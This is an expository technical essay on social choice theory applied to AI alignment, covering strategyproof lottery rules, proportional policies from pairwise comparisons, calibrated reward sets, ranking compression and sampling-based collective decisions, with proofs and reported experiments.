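A lottery rule is strategyproof if voters can never raise their expected utility by casting a false ballot, for any utilities consistent with their true ranking. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof lottery rules that never pick an option when everyone prefers another. Under these rules, some voters may have a higher chance of being drawn as dictator than others.

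The theorem implies that no strategyproof lottery rule is Condorcet-consistent. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) gives a short proof that uses the three-way cycle. Suppose three people rank a-c-b, b-c-a and c-a-b. Option c beats each of the others by two votes to one, so a Condorcet-consistent rule picks it. If the first person reports a-b-c instead, the ballots form the three-way cycle. The rule must then give at least one option some chance, and we can suppose it is a because the argument for b or c is the same with the names changed. The lie therefore gives the first person a chance of getting their favourite, which is worth the risk if they care enough about it. This conflict comes from cycles, and choosing the median favourite avoids it when preferences are single-peaked and the number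 of voters is odd.

Brandt and colleagues also prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m, where m is the number of options. The *randomised Copeland rule*, which makes each option's probability proportional to its number of majority wins, reaches this limit. In the 60/40 profile, it gives option a a probability of two thirds and option b one third. In other profiles, it can pick an option that everybody ranks below another. The less often a strategyproof rule picks such options, the closer it must be to a random dictatorship.

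### Group sizes that comparisons do not reveal

Random dictatorship needs people's first choices, and pairwise comparisons do not always reveal these. Kim and colleagues show this with two populations:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | a third each: x-y-z, y-x-z, z-x-y | two thirds x-y-z, one third z-y-x |
| Prefer x to y | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Prefer x to z | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Prefer y to z | 2/3 | 2/3 |
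| First choices of x, y, z | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |

A training method that uses only the pairwise shares must produce the same policy for both populations. Random dictatorship gives them different policies, so no such method can implement it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly reports that the average reward across users cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons.

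The obstacle is the kind of data, and developers could collect other kinds. If the list of answers is short, they could ask people for their favourite. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for collecting ternary preferences, which involve three answers at a time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) addresses a different problem, which arises when labelers must pick an answer even if they have no clear preference. An even split could then mean that two camps disagree or that labelers are indifferent, and letting them abstain would help to distinguish the two.

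A method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee groups only a limited fraction of their proportional share. Suppose people split evenly on every pair among M answers. Any policy must give at least one answer, say x, a probability of 1/M or less. The even splits are consistent with half the people ranking x first, the other half ranking it last, and both halves splitting evenly over the rest. x's proportional share is then one half, but it gets at most 1/M, which is 2/M of that share. No such method can therefore guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share on every profile. With two answers this is no restriction, but with ten the guarantee is at most 20 per cent. This limit differs from the 2/m that Brandt and colleagues found, which applies even to rules that use everyone's full ranking.

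### A rule based on the lowest pairwise support

Comparisons do limit how large each group can be. Everyone who ranks an answer first also prefers it to each other answer. Kim and colleagues therefore take, for each answer i,

uᵢ = the smallest share of people who prefer i to another answer,

where the minimum runs over all the other answers. The share who rank i first cannot exceed uᵢ. Their rule makes each answer's probability proportional to this upper bound:

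πᵢ = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M).

In the 60/40 profile, option a has 60 per cent support against each of the other two options, so its u is 0.6. Option b has 40 per cent support against a and 100 per cent against c, so its u is 0.4. Nobody prefers c to b, so c's u is 0. The next table adds the three-way cycle, the unequal cycle that Nash learning distorted, and the two populations above.

| Profile | Values of u | Sum | Probabilities |
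|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 profile | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1 | 60%, 40%, 0% |
| Three-way cycle | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | a third each |
| Unequal cycle (40 a-b-c, 35 b-c-a, 25 c-a-b) | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1 | 40%, 35%, 25% |
| Population 1 or 2 | 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4/3 | 50%, 25%, 25% |

When the values of u add up to 1, the comparisons determine the group sizes, because the shares also add up to 1 and none can exceed its bound. In the unequal cycle, the rule matches the group sizes exactly, whereas Nash learning gave 50, 20 and 30 per cent. When the sum is larger than 1, every group gets at least its share divided by the sum. In populations 1 and 2, this means at least three quarters of its share. Developers can calculate this guarantee from their data without knowing the true group sizes.

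A short calculation, which the paper leaves out, shows that the rule always reaches the 2/M limit. For any two answers i and j, uᵢ is at most the share who prefer i to j, and uⱼ is at most the share who prefer j to i, so uᵢ + uⱼ is at most 1. Since this holds for every pair, the M values add up to at most M/2, and each group therefore gets at least 2/M of its share.

That guarantee weakens as the list of answers grows, which is a serious problem for language models because they can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose the 60/40 profile has ten versions of answer a instead of one, and both groups split evenly on every pair of versions. Each version then has a u of 0.5, while b still has 0.4. The probability of b falls from 40 per cent to about 7 per cent, although 40 per cent of people still like it best. Random dictatorship would still choose b 40 per cent of the time.

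The rule never gives an answer that everyone ranks below another, since such an answer has a u of 0. Moving an answer up somebody's ranking never lowers its probability. The rule also satisfies γ-PBM with both numbers equal to one half. However a group with share w votes, other people's first choices keep the remaining values of u at a total of at least 1 − w. If the group's favourite has support u, its probability is therefore at most

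u / (u + 1 − w) ≤ (1 + w)/2.

In the 60/40 profile this formula gives 60 per cent for a and 40 per cent for b, so neither group can gain by lying. But Gibbard's theorem implies that the rule is not strategyproof in general, since it is not a random dictatorship and never picks an answer if everyone prefers some other answer to it. In population 1, the people who rank y-x-z can report y-z-x, which turns the profile into the three-way cycle and raises the probability of y from 25 to 33 per cent. This lie makes the result fairer, because a third of the people like y best.

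### Leaning towards the majority

Developers may want to favour answers with broad support without ignoring everybody else. As a compromise, Kim and colleagues make each answer's probability proportional to uᵢe^(βuᵢ), where β is zero or more. Setting β = 0 gives the original rule. In the 60/40 profile, answer a gets 65 per cent at β = 1 and 92 per cent at β = 10. In the three-way cycle, β makes no difference because all three u values are equal.

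As β grows without limit, the policy converges to choosing the answer with the highest u. This limit is Condorcet-consistent because a Condorcet winner's lowest support is above one half, while every other answer has less than half against that winner. With any finite β, b still has some probability in the 60/40 profile, so no value of β meets both requirements.

To apply the method to a language model, Kim and colleagues first train the model to pick, for any answer, the rival that people most often prefer to it. This gives an estimate of u. They then train the model towards the resulting probabilities. They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset, and the training method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model.

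The colour test asked for a favourite among ten colours and used 1,000 simulated people. In two further tests, 80 per cent of the simulated population wanted one kind of answer and 20 per cent wanted another. One test varied the answers' level of expertise (for a schoolchild or a PhD student) and the other varied their style (friendly or unfriendly). In the film test, the *win rate* is the chance that a random person prefers the policy's answer to a randomly picked film. In the other tests, it is the chance that they prefer the policy's answer to the original model's. The last two columns give the worst-served group's probability as a percentage of its proper share. The standard method is RLHF for the films and direct preference optimisation for the language model.

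| Test | Win rate, β = 0 | Win rate, standard method | Worst-served group, β = 0 | Worst-served group, standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.9% | 77.8% | 48.7% | 0% |
| Colours | 61.6% | 85.7% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| Style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 50.1% | 37.9% |

The film results agree well with the theory. Nash learning performed much like RLHF, winning 77.1 per cent of the time and giving the worst-served group nothing. When one group strategically misreported its preferences, its favourite gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under the compromise rule with β = 1.

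Kim and colleagues seem generous in calling u a meaningfully tight estimate of the group sizes. The average u was 0.19, almost four times the average group's true share of 0.05. These figures guarantee each group only about 26 per cent of its share, and the worst-served group did better than that partly by luck.

The language-model results are much weaker. In the colour test, the worst-served group got 8.8 per cent of its share, whereas the exact rule guarantees at least 20 per cent with ten answers. Even naming a colour uniformly at random would guarantee 10 per cent. In the expertise and style tests, which had only two kinds of answer, the exact rule would match the 80/20 split perfectly. Kim and colleagues attribute the shortfall to noise from the AI model that sorted the answers into kinds. The penalty that kept the trained model close to the original probably also contributed. The experiments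 show that the method moves a language model towards proportionality, but they don't show that it gets close.

### A shared second choice

Both axioms depend only on first choices, so a proportional policy can miss a good compromise. Suppose half the people rank a-c-b and the other half rank b-c-a. Brandt and colleagues point out that choosing c, the shared second choice, seems reasonable in such cases, but random dictatorship never chooses it.

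This example also shows that α-PPA conflicts with the proportional veto core, the set of options left when each group may block a share of the options matching its size. The argument is a derivation from the two definitions, not a published theorem:

1. Each half has a share of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 options, which gives it one veto.
2. The people who rank a-c-b prefer both a and c to b, so their one veto is enough to block b. In the same way, the people who rank b-c-a block a.
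3. Nobody blocks c. Each half prefers only one option to it and would need two vetoes to secure that option. No larger group agrees on anything better than c, so c is the only option in the core.
4. Under α-PPA, a and b must each have a probability of at least α/2. Any such policy therefore picks an option outside the core with a probability of at least α.

A policy that picks c 95 per cent of the time can therefore guarantee each group at most 5 per cent of its share. Random dictatorship never picks c. Kim and colleagues' rule gives each option a probability of one third, because people are evenly split between the two options in every pair.

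Majorities do not cause this conflict, since every pair of options is tied and the profile is single-peaked, with c in the middle. The 60/40 profile produces the same conflict, because only b is in the core and α-PPA requires a probability of at least 0.6α for a. There is no conflict in the three-way cycle, where all three options are in the core and a policy that chooses each option a third of the time meets both requirements.

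Which demand should give way depends on how good the compromise is. Suppose everyone's first choice is worth 1 to them and their last choice 0. They all prefer c to an even lottery between a and b if c is worth more than 0.5 to each of them, and they all prefer the lottery if it is worth less, even though their rankings of a, b and c are the same in both cases. For matters of taste, where a last choice does little harm, the lottery seems reasonable. If each half would find the other half's favorite answer insulting, c is probably better.

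### Random dictatorship inside one model

Random dictatorship is also the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, which looks for strategyproof ways to train a model. The paper considers a model that repeatedly chooses between two answers. It assumes each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and measures welfare by how much better people do, on average, than if a coin toss decided.

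People do best to vote for the answer they prefer when each choice is settled by a separate vote in which extra support never hurts an answer, because their vote then affects only that choice. Random dictatorship with a new person drawn for each choice meets these conditions, and so does majority voting. Gibbard's theorem does not rule out majority voting here because it assumes that people may have any preferences over the possible outcomes, not just those that follow from weighted features.

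In the three-way cycle, however, majority voting on each pair serves people no better than coin tosses if the three pairs come up equally often, because each person's gains and losses cancel.

The researchers prove that a single model can give everyone the same average welfare as random dictatorship with a separate model for each person, either exactly or as closely as developers like, because the single model's answers are random. Ordinary RLHF comes close to this when labelers nearly always pick the answer they prefer and each labeler has the same weight on every choice. Kim and colleagues reach a different conclusion about RLHF because they assume that the model always gives the answer with the highest reward, whereas here it gives each answer as often as the fitted reward model predicts people would prefer it.

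The equivalence holds for average welfare but not for each individual choice. In the 60/40 profile, the fitted model picks a too rarely against b and too often against c, and these errors offset each other in the average. The equivalence also depends on the model choosing between two answers at a time, with pairs appearing in the same proportions as in training. When the model chooses among all three answers at once, from equal starting probabilities, it gives b more often than a. Language models in ordinary use choose among everything they could write, so the equivalence is weak evidence that RLHF treats groups proportionally in practice.

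RLHF also does not encourage honesty when labelers sometimes pick the answer they like less, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A labeler can then gain by picking their preferred answer more often than the strength of their preference justifies.

Honesty can also be costly, because random dictatorship ignores how much people care. If one person in a hundred cares enormously about getting x and the others slightly prefer y, it picks y 99 per cent of the time. The researchers prove that there is no limit to how much welfare it can waste in such cases. On real preferences, they measured the loss relative to the highest possible average welfare:

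| Preferences about | Welfare lost | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Chatbot replies | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

The loss was smallest where people agreed most. Among 2,387 people who compared chatbot replies, random dictatorship left some worse off than coin tosses would have. Maximising average welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum can prevent this. The minimum protects people from bad outcomes more directly than a veto based on rankings, because it depends on how much they would lose. But the method also gives more weight to people who report stronger preferences, so people can gain by exaggerating.

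## Several reward models, or one averaged rule, for a divided population

A proportional policy divides one model's answers among groups, but it does not preserve anyone's full ranking. Developers could instead train several weighted reward models, each with its own consistent ranking. Three equally weighted rewards that rank the answers a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b match the majorities in the three-way cycle, which no single reward can do. Developers could also take the opposite approach and average everyone's values into one fixed rule. If they use that rule for many decisions, a group that loses one comparison may win another.

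### Pairwise calibration

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines a weighted set of rewards as *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the rewards that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. Developers do not need to know who made each comparison or which group anyone belongs to.

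A set can also be approximately calibrated. For a given prompt and pair of answers, let p be the share of people who prefer the first answer and q the total weight of the rewards that score it higher. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (q − p)² over typical prompts and pairs of the original language model's answers to them is at most ε.

Each reward counts as one whole vote for the answer it scores higher, however small the lead. A single reward therefore always predicts that either 100 per cent or 0 per cent of people prefer one answer to another. In the 60/40 profile, its average error is at least 0.107, the error for the ranking a-b-c. Two rewards have no error if one has the ranking a-b-c and weight 0.6 and the other has b-c-a and weight 0.4.

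A set of 1/(4ε) rewards, rounded up, is enough to keep the average squared error at or below ε. If we draw k people at random and give each person's reward a weight of 1/k, the share of the sample that prefers x to y has variance p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share in the population. This variance is at most 1/(4k), so the expected average squared error is too, and at least one sample has an error no larger than that. For an error of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical miss of ten percentage points, 25 rewards are enough for any number of people, prompts and answers.

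Perfect calibration is harder to achieve. For one prompt with m answers, a perfectly calibrated set of m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rewards always exists, but finding it is NP-hard even if developers know the true preference share for every pair. A fast method would also solve the hard problem of finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest preferences in a given list of pairwise preferences.

Calibration also does not recover people's real rankings. The same two rewards, x-y-z with weight 2/3 and z-y-x with weight 1/3, are perfectly calibrated for both of the populations that pairwise comparisons could not distinguish. Neither reward ranks y first, although a third of the first population likes it best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that overcoming it would require rankings, or choices from larger sets of answers.

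They also want to keep extreme rewards out of the set. A reward's *disagreement score* is the chance that it orders a random pair differently from a random person. The reward is an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest achievable score, plus an allowance for calibration error, where β is at least 2. They prove that outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight and that removing them does limited damage to calibration.

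But this test can remove the reward that represents an ordinary minority. Suppose 80 per cent of people share one ranking, 20 per cent hold the reverse, and each group has one reward that matches its ranking perfectly. The majority's reward has a score of 0.2 and the minority's has 0.8. If β is 3, the cut-off is 0.6, so the test removes the minority's only reward.

### Training and tests

Developers never see anyone's complete ranking, so they cannot build the set by copying the rankings of a sample of people. Halpern and colleagues instead build it one reward at a time. They train the first on the share of annotators who preferred each answer, whereas developers more often use only the majority's choice. For every pair of answers, they then calculate the gap between the observed share and the share the current set predicts. They train the next reward to reproduce these gaps, add it to the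 set and choose all the weights again.

They fitted eight rewards, built on the language model Llama-3-8B, to each of four datasets with several judgments per pair:

| Dataset | Pairs | Judgments per pair | Average size of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

The judgments in PersonalLLM come from ten existing reward models, while those in the other datasets come from people. On prompts not used in training, sets of two to four rewards had a lower error than the best possible single reward, and the gains levelled off at about six rewards.

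The single reward in this comparison was an ideal one that matched the majority's choice on every test pair, which makes the result more impressive. But it always had to predict 100 per cent or 0 per cent, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model does not. In the 60/40 profile, the Bradley-Terry fit misses each of the three shares by 18 points, for an average error of 0.032, less than a third of the ideal single reward's 0.107. The experiments therefore leave open whether several rewards predict disagreement better than one Bradley-Terry model. The comparison is fairer for a language model that fully optimises its reward, because it always gives the highest-reward answer, however narrow the lead.

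Halpern and colleagues tested whether the rewards differed by using each one to rank 100 answers per prompt for 50 prompts. The rankings differed clearly, though less so for Reddit TL;DR. The differences are less striking in the examples they print. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, the top-ranked answers under the first five rewards were all cautious and differed mainly in length and emphasis. The rewards may reflect different preferences about style more than opposed values, or the language model that wrote the answers may rarely have produced bolder ones.

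### Compressing many rankings into a few

If people's full rankings are available, we can ask for more than a small average error. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study how to represent n rankings by k output rankings of equal weight, so that each output stands for n/k people. The outputs may repeat, and they may be rankings that nobody holds. The three axioms apply to every whole number t from 1 to k:

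- **Positional proportionality.** If at least t × n/k people place an option in their top ℓ, at least t outputs do so too.
- **Pairwise proportionality.** If at least t × n/k people prefer x to y, at least t outputs rank x above y.
- **Proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC).** If at least t × n/k people rank the same set of options above all others, at least t outputs do so too.

In the 60/40 profile, if there are five outputs, each represents 20 people, and three copies of a-b-c and two of b-c-a satisfy all three axioms. If there are only two outputs, each represents 50 people. Two copies of a-b-c then satisfy all three axioms, although the minority of 40 people has no output of its own.

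Positional proportionality is always achievable. We can construct the outputs by filling in a table with one row for each place in the ranking and one column for each of the k outputs. We enter each option often enough to meet its requirement for the first row, then for the first two rows, and so on. The n people's rankings contain ℓn top-ℓ places in total, so the requirements always fit into the ℓk cells of the first ℓ rows.

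The full table contains every option exactly k times, but a column might list the same option twice. We can fix this by reordering the entries within each row. Any s rows have sk cells, and no option fills more than k of them, so those rows contain at least s different options. By Hall's marriage theorem, we can pick a different option from every row, which gives one complete ranking. We then remove those entries and repeat the step to get the other rankings.

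PSC can also always be satisfied. A ranking can be treated as a path that starts from the empty set and adds one option at a time, so a-b-c passes through {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}. PSC sets a minimum number of output paths through each set. If every person's path carries k/n units of flow, the total is k units and every set gets at least its minimum. By a standard theorem about networks, a flow of k whole units can also meet these minimums, and it splits into k complete paths, which are the output rankings. Efficient algorithms exist for both constructions.

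Both depend on being allowed to output rankings that nobody submitted. If every output must be a submitted ranking, there is a profile with four people, six options and two outputs for which no choice of outputs satisfies any of the three axioms.

### Why pairwise proportionality can fail

Pairwise proportionality, the axiom closest to calibration, cannot always be met. For every k ≥ 2 and n ≥ k + 2, Halpern and colleagues construct a profile for which no k outputs satisfy it.

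Their simplest case has four people, two outputs and 24 options. Both outputs must follow any preference that all four people share, and at least one output must follow any preference that two or three of them share. The options form four groups of six, numbered 1 to 6 within each group, with these preferences:

- In every group, all four people prefer 2 to 3, 4 to 5 and 6 to 1. Two of the four prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 3 to 4, and two prefer 5 to 6.
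- All four people prefer every even option in a group to every odd option in the next group. The fourth group is followed by the first.

Four real rankings can produce this pattern. One person puts the even options of the first group at the top and its odd options at the bottom. The other three groups come in between, in order, each listed cyclically from 1 to 6, starting at 6, 4 and 2 respectively. The other three people each do the same with a different group at the top and bottom.

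Now suppose two outputs satisfy the axiom.

1. Imagine that in every group the first output ranks some odd option above the even option that follows it, such as 1 above 2. By unanimity, that even option is above every odd option in the next group, including the one that starts the next such pair. Continuing through all four groups leads back to the start, so the output would contain a cycle.
2. In at least one group, then, the first output does not rank 1 above 2, 3 above 4 or 5 above 6. The second output must do all three. It must also follow the unanimous preferences for 2 over 3, 4 over 5 and 6 over 1, and these six comparisons form a cycle.

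The proof for other values of k and n is similar, and the range of values is exact. With n = k + 1, for example, we can leave out any one person's ranking. A preference that requires t outputs has more than t supporters, so at least t remain.

Failures may be rare in small cases, since an exhaustive search with four people, two outputs and up to seven options found none. On single-peaked profiles, k outputs can always meet all three axioms at once. The conflict among the axioms therefore depends on the kind of cyclic pattern that single-peaked preferences exclude, whereas the conflict between majority rule and the veto core does not.

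Approximate calibration is possible despite this theorem because it is a weaker requirement. Pairwise proportionality requires the outputs to be within 1/k of the true share on every pair, while the sampling argument shows only that the average error is at most 1/(2√k). With 25 outputs, the first bound is less than four percentage points on every pair, and the second is at most ten points on average.

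An average can also hide a complete failure on a few pairs. The 24 options form 276 pairs. If people split evenly on one pair but both outputs order it the same way, that pair's squared error is 0.25, which adds less than 0.001 to the average. A set of rewards can therefore be well calibrated and still fail to reflect a group's preference on the one question that group cares about.

It is unknown whether the outputs can always come within one output of the required number on every pair. When k is even, they can meet half of every requirement if half of them use the same ranking and the other half use its reverse. But in the 60/40 profile, half the outputs would rank c above b, although nobody in the population does.

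### One set of weights for every decision

Some decisions have to be made repeatedly, such as which organisation should receive a food donation or which patient should receive a kidney. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) consider rules that score each item by a weighted sum of its features and rank the items by score. Each person has their own weights, and the group must combine them into one set of weights for all future batches of items.

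Their standard is *individual proportionality*. If a share α of the population has the same weights, those people should agree with the collective ranking on at least a share α of all pairs of items, on average over many batches.

The usual method takes the arithmetic mean of everyone's weights. Suppose there are two features, 60 per cent of people have weights (1, 0) and 40 per cent have (−1, 0). The mean is

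0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−1, 0) = (0.2, 0).

Only the direction of the weights affects a ranking, so this rule ranks every batch as the majority does. The 40 per cent disagree with every comparison, and would still do so if they were 49 per cent.

The *angular mean* is the direction that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to people's weights. At an angle x from the majority's direction, this sum is 0.6x² + 0.4(180 − x)², which is smallest at 72 degrees. If the items are spread equally in all directions, two sets of weights at an angle θ order a pair differently with probability θ/180. The majority therefore agrees with the rule on 60 per cent of pairs and the minority on 40 per cent.

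The angular mean guarantees every group its share in this way only if it is within (1 − α)π of each group's direction, with angles now in radians. Baharav and colleagues prove that it always is, for any number of features. If it were at a greater angle l from some group, we could move it by s = 2πα directly away from that group, past the opposite point of the sphere.

- At a minimum, the pulls from different people balance. In flat space the move would therefore add exactly s² to the weighted sum of squares, and on a sphere it adds no more.
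- The group's new angle is not l + s but 2π − l − s, because the way round the other side is shorter. This saves α[(l + s)² − (2π − l − s)²] = 4πα(l + s − π), which is more than 4π²α², or s².

The sum would fall, so the starting point could not have been the minimum.

In the example with two opposed groups, the angular mean achieves proportionality by ranking items mainly on a feature that neither group gives any weight. Its weights are about (0.31, 0.95) or (0.31, −0.95), where the second number is the weight on that feature. The feature works like a lottery between the two groups, which may be harmless if it is a random number but not if it is a patient's age.

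Individual proportionality can be demanding or weak, depending on the profile. In the 60/40 profile, the only ranking that gives both groups their share of the three pairs is b-a-c, which agrees with each group on two. In the three-way cycle, always using one group's own ranking, a-b-c, meets the standard because it agrees with each of the other groups on one pair in three. The standard can therefore allow one third of the people to dictate the ranking. The angular mean does this if three equal groups have weights 120 degrees apart.

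### Agreement within each batch

People may also want their share within each batch, since patients waiting for a kidney today will not benefit from tomorrow's ranking. Baharav and colleagues divide each group's agreement in a batch by its proportional share, take the lowest ratio in each batch, and average these ratios over all batches. No fixed set of weights can guarantee an average of 1.

Suppose a batch has three items, and one third of the people have weights opposite to everyone else's. The minority's share is one of the three pairs, and the majority's is two. The two groups disagree on every pair, so their agreements with the rule add up to three, and the lower of their two results cannot exceed 1. But in some batches the items lie almost on a line, so the rule agrees with one group on every pair and with the other on none. These batches score 0 and pull the average below 1.

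The obstacle is the fixed rule rather than disagreement among voters. *Proportional Sequential Borda*, which Patrick Lederer introduced in 2025, makes a new ranking for each batch. It repeatedly picks the item with the highest Borda score, then reduces each voter's weight according to how much they contributed to that score. This guarantees all voters their share of pairs, rounded down, in every batch.

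Larger batches reduce the problem for fixed rules, because the items in a large batch rarely all lie near a line. For two groups of 60 and 40 per cent, the general bound guarantees an average of at least 0.79 for the angular mean with 100 items, but only 0.34 with ten. The bound is not useful for very small groups, because the possible loss is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share.

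Baharav and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets. The Moral Machine data are about whom a self-driving car should spare, with one set of weights for each of 137 countries. The other two datasets cover 404 people's views on kidney allocation and 19 people's views on food donations. On the full data, voters' weights were so similar that the method hardly mattered. Under either mean, the worst-off voter agreed with about 81 per cent of comparisons for the Moral Machine, 33 per cent for kidneys and 58 per cent for food donations.

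To create more disagreement, they kept only the two features in each dataset that made the angles between voters vary most. For kidneys, these were past alcoholism and a criminal record. The table converts their results into the worst-off voter's percentage of agreement, for batches of ten items:

| Two-feature data | Proportional share | Arithmetic mean | Angular mean | Borda | Proportional Sequential Borda |
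|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 0.73% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 22% |
| Kidneys | 0.25% | 0.07% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 19% |
| Food donations | 5.3% | 10% | 15% | 9% | 30% |

The arithmetic mean fell short of the proportional share in two of the three datasets, and the angular mean exceeded it in all three. Within batches, the worst-off voter under the angular mean received on average 2.1 times the proportional share in the kidney data, 2.6 times in the food donation data and about the proportional share in the Moral Machine data.

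These are small successes, however. A voter who agrees with 0.8 per cent of comparisons does far worse than under a random ranking, which would give every voter 50 per cent on average. When each voter counts as a separate group, individual proportionality requires so little that a rule can satisfy it and still treat some people very badly.

### When one answer must serve everyone

Depending on how developers use it, a set of rewards may resolve the conflict or only postpone it until the model has to answer. One option Halpern and colleagues suggest is to let each user choose the reward that suits them, which leaves no conflict if the answer concerns only that user.

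The model could also pick a reward at random for each request, with probabilities proportional to the weights. If it fully optimises the reward it picks, this is random dictatorship with rewards in place of people, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses. It can also miss a group's favourite. Neither of the two rewards in the example ranks y first, so the model would never choose y.

A system can also show several answers side by side, which suits advice and brainstorming. Merging them into a single answer requires a rule for combining the rewards, and the objection is right about this step. A perfectly calibrated set of rewards has the same pairwise shares as the population, so any rule that uses only those shares, such as Borda scoring, the Copeland rule or a maximal lottery, gives the same result for the rewards as for the people. In the three-way cycle, the three rewards disagree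 exactly as the three groups do.

With several reward models, developers can choose the aggregation rule openly instead of leaving it to the Bradley-Terry fit. They could use a lottery for matters of taste and a veto for answers that some people would find very harmful, and they could change the rule without collecting new comparisons. Calibration alone would not be enough for a veto, which depends on full rankings. For highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's split.

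An allocation system could also draw one person's weights at random for each batch instead of using the angular mean. Every group would then agree with at least its proportional share of comparisons on average, whatever the items were like. The advantage of the angular mean is that every patient faces the same published weights. But where it balances opposed groups by relying on a feature that neither cares about, an open lottery would be easier to justify.

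## Deciding for a population from a sample or through representatives

Most of the rules so far need everyone's rankings, or at least the exact share of people who hold each preference. Governments and AI developers seldom have this information. A jury of twelve decides on behalf of a whole country, and the developers of a language model ask some raters about some prompts, then apply the answers everywhere. In many countries, people vote only for a representative of their district, and the representatives decide the rest. Sampling and representation each have their own impossibility theorems.

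### One ranking per issue from a limited sample

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models collective decisions made from a sample. There are many issues, each with the same number of possible outcomes, and every person ranks the outcomes of every issue. The mechanism receives only a finite sample of randomly drawn person-issue pairs, each with that person's ranking of that issue's outcomes. Important issues are drawn more often. The mechanism must use this sample to produce one collective ranking per issue.

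The list must also come from a set of permitted lists. If the issues are which building project each province should start, the permitted lists are the combinations of compatible projects. If the mechanism is training a language model, they are the combinations the model can learn.

Sampling works well when each issue has only two outcomes. Qiu's majority mechanism picks the permitted list that agrees with the sample most often. With a large enough sample, this list very probably agrees with the whole population almost as often as the best permitted list. The required sample size is roughly proportional to the *VC dimension* of the permitted set, which is the largest number of issues on which the permitted lists include every combination of outcomes.

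In this model, pairwise comparisons of a, b and c are three issues: a or b, b or c, and c or a. Rewards cannot form a cycle, so only six of the eight combinations are permitted. Every combination is possible on any two issues but not on all three, so the VC dimension is 2. In the 60/40 profile, the ranking a-b-c agrees with 73 per cent of all judgments, more than any other, and will be selected if the sample is large. In the three-way cycle, a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b each agree with 56 per cent, so which of them is selected depends on chance variation in the sample.

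This kind of accuracy does not help the 40. If 11 randomly drawn people vote on a against b, the majority of the population loses about a quarter of the time. With 101 people, the majority loses about 2 per cent of the time, so a larger sample makes it more likely that the 40 get their last choice.

The sample also leaves out which judgments came from the same person. Suppose 100 people split 60 to 40 on each of ten yes-or-no issues. The same 40 people might lose every vote, or the losers might change from issue to issue so that everyone wins six times. Both populations produce the same kind of sample, so no mechanism in Qiu's model can distinguish a permanent minority from a series of temporary ones. Developers could distinguish them by asking each rater about many issues and keeping each rater's answers together.

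### Three axioms for large samples

With three or more outcomes per issue, Qiu restates Arrow's conditions in terms of probability. Let S be the sample, |S| its size and f(S) the list that the mechanism produces. An event happens *reliably* if its probability is at least 1 − e^(−α|S|) for some positive constant α that does not depend on the sample size. (Qiu prints the exponent without its minus sign.)

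- **Probabilistic Pareto efficiency.** The mechanism should not rank y above x against everyone's wishes if it could simply swap them. Formally, let R and R′ be permitted lists that differ only on one issue, where R ranks x above y and R′ is R with x and y swapped. If everyone prefers x to y, then reliably f(S) ≠ R′.
- **Probabilistic independence.** The collective order of x and y should depend only on how people compare x with y. Formally, suppose two populations differ only on one issue, and the same share of people prefer x to y in both. If S and S′ are samples from the two populations, then f(S) and f(S′) reliably put x and y in the same order.
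- **Probabilistic convergence.** The mechanism should settle on one order of x and y unless people are evenly split. Formally, if the share who prefer x to y is not exactly one half, there is one order of x and y that f(S) reliably contains.

Qiu does not need a separate axiom against dictators because the sample does not identify anyone, so groups of equal size have equal influence. If a group smaller than half could always get its way, so could another group of the same size that wanted the opposite, which is a contradiction.

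Qiu's *weak* theorem covers the case where every list is permitted. If each issue has at least three outcomes, no mechanism meets all three axioms for every population. The proof turns such a mechanism into a voting rule of the kind Arrow ruled out:

1. Take an odd number of voters and divide the population into equally many blocks of equal size. Everyone in a block has the ranking of one voter.
2. No pair of outcomes can be tied, so by convergence the mechanism settles on one order for each pair as the sample grows. This gives a fixed collective ranking for every combination of the voters' rankings.
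3. Efficiency and independence now imply Arrow's weak Pareto and independence conditions, so one of the voters must be a dictator. But the mechanism treats all blocks alike, which is a contradiction.

With three blocks, the three-way cycle is enough to show the conflict. As in the proof of Arrow's theorem, either two thirds of the people prevail on every pair or one third does, and both cases produce a collective cycle.

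### Privileged orderings and the jury

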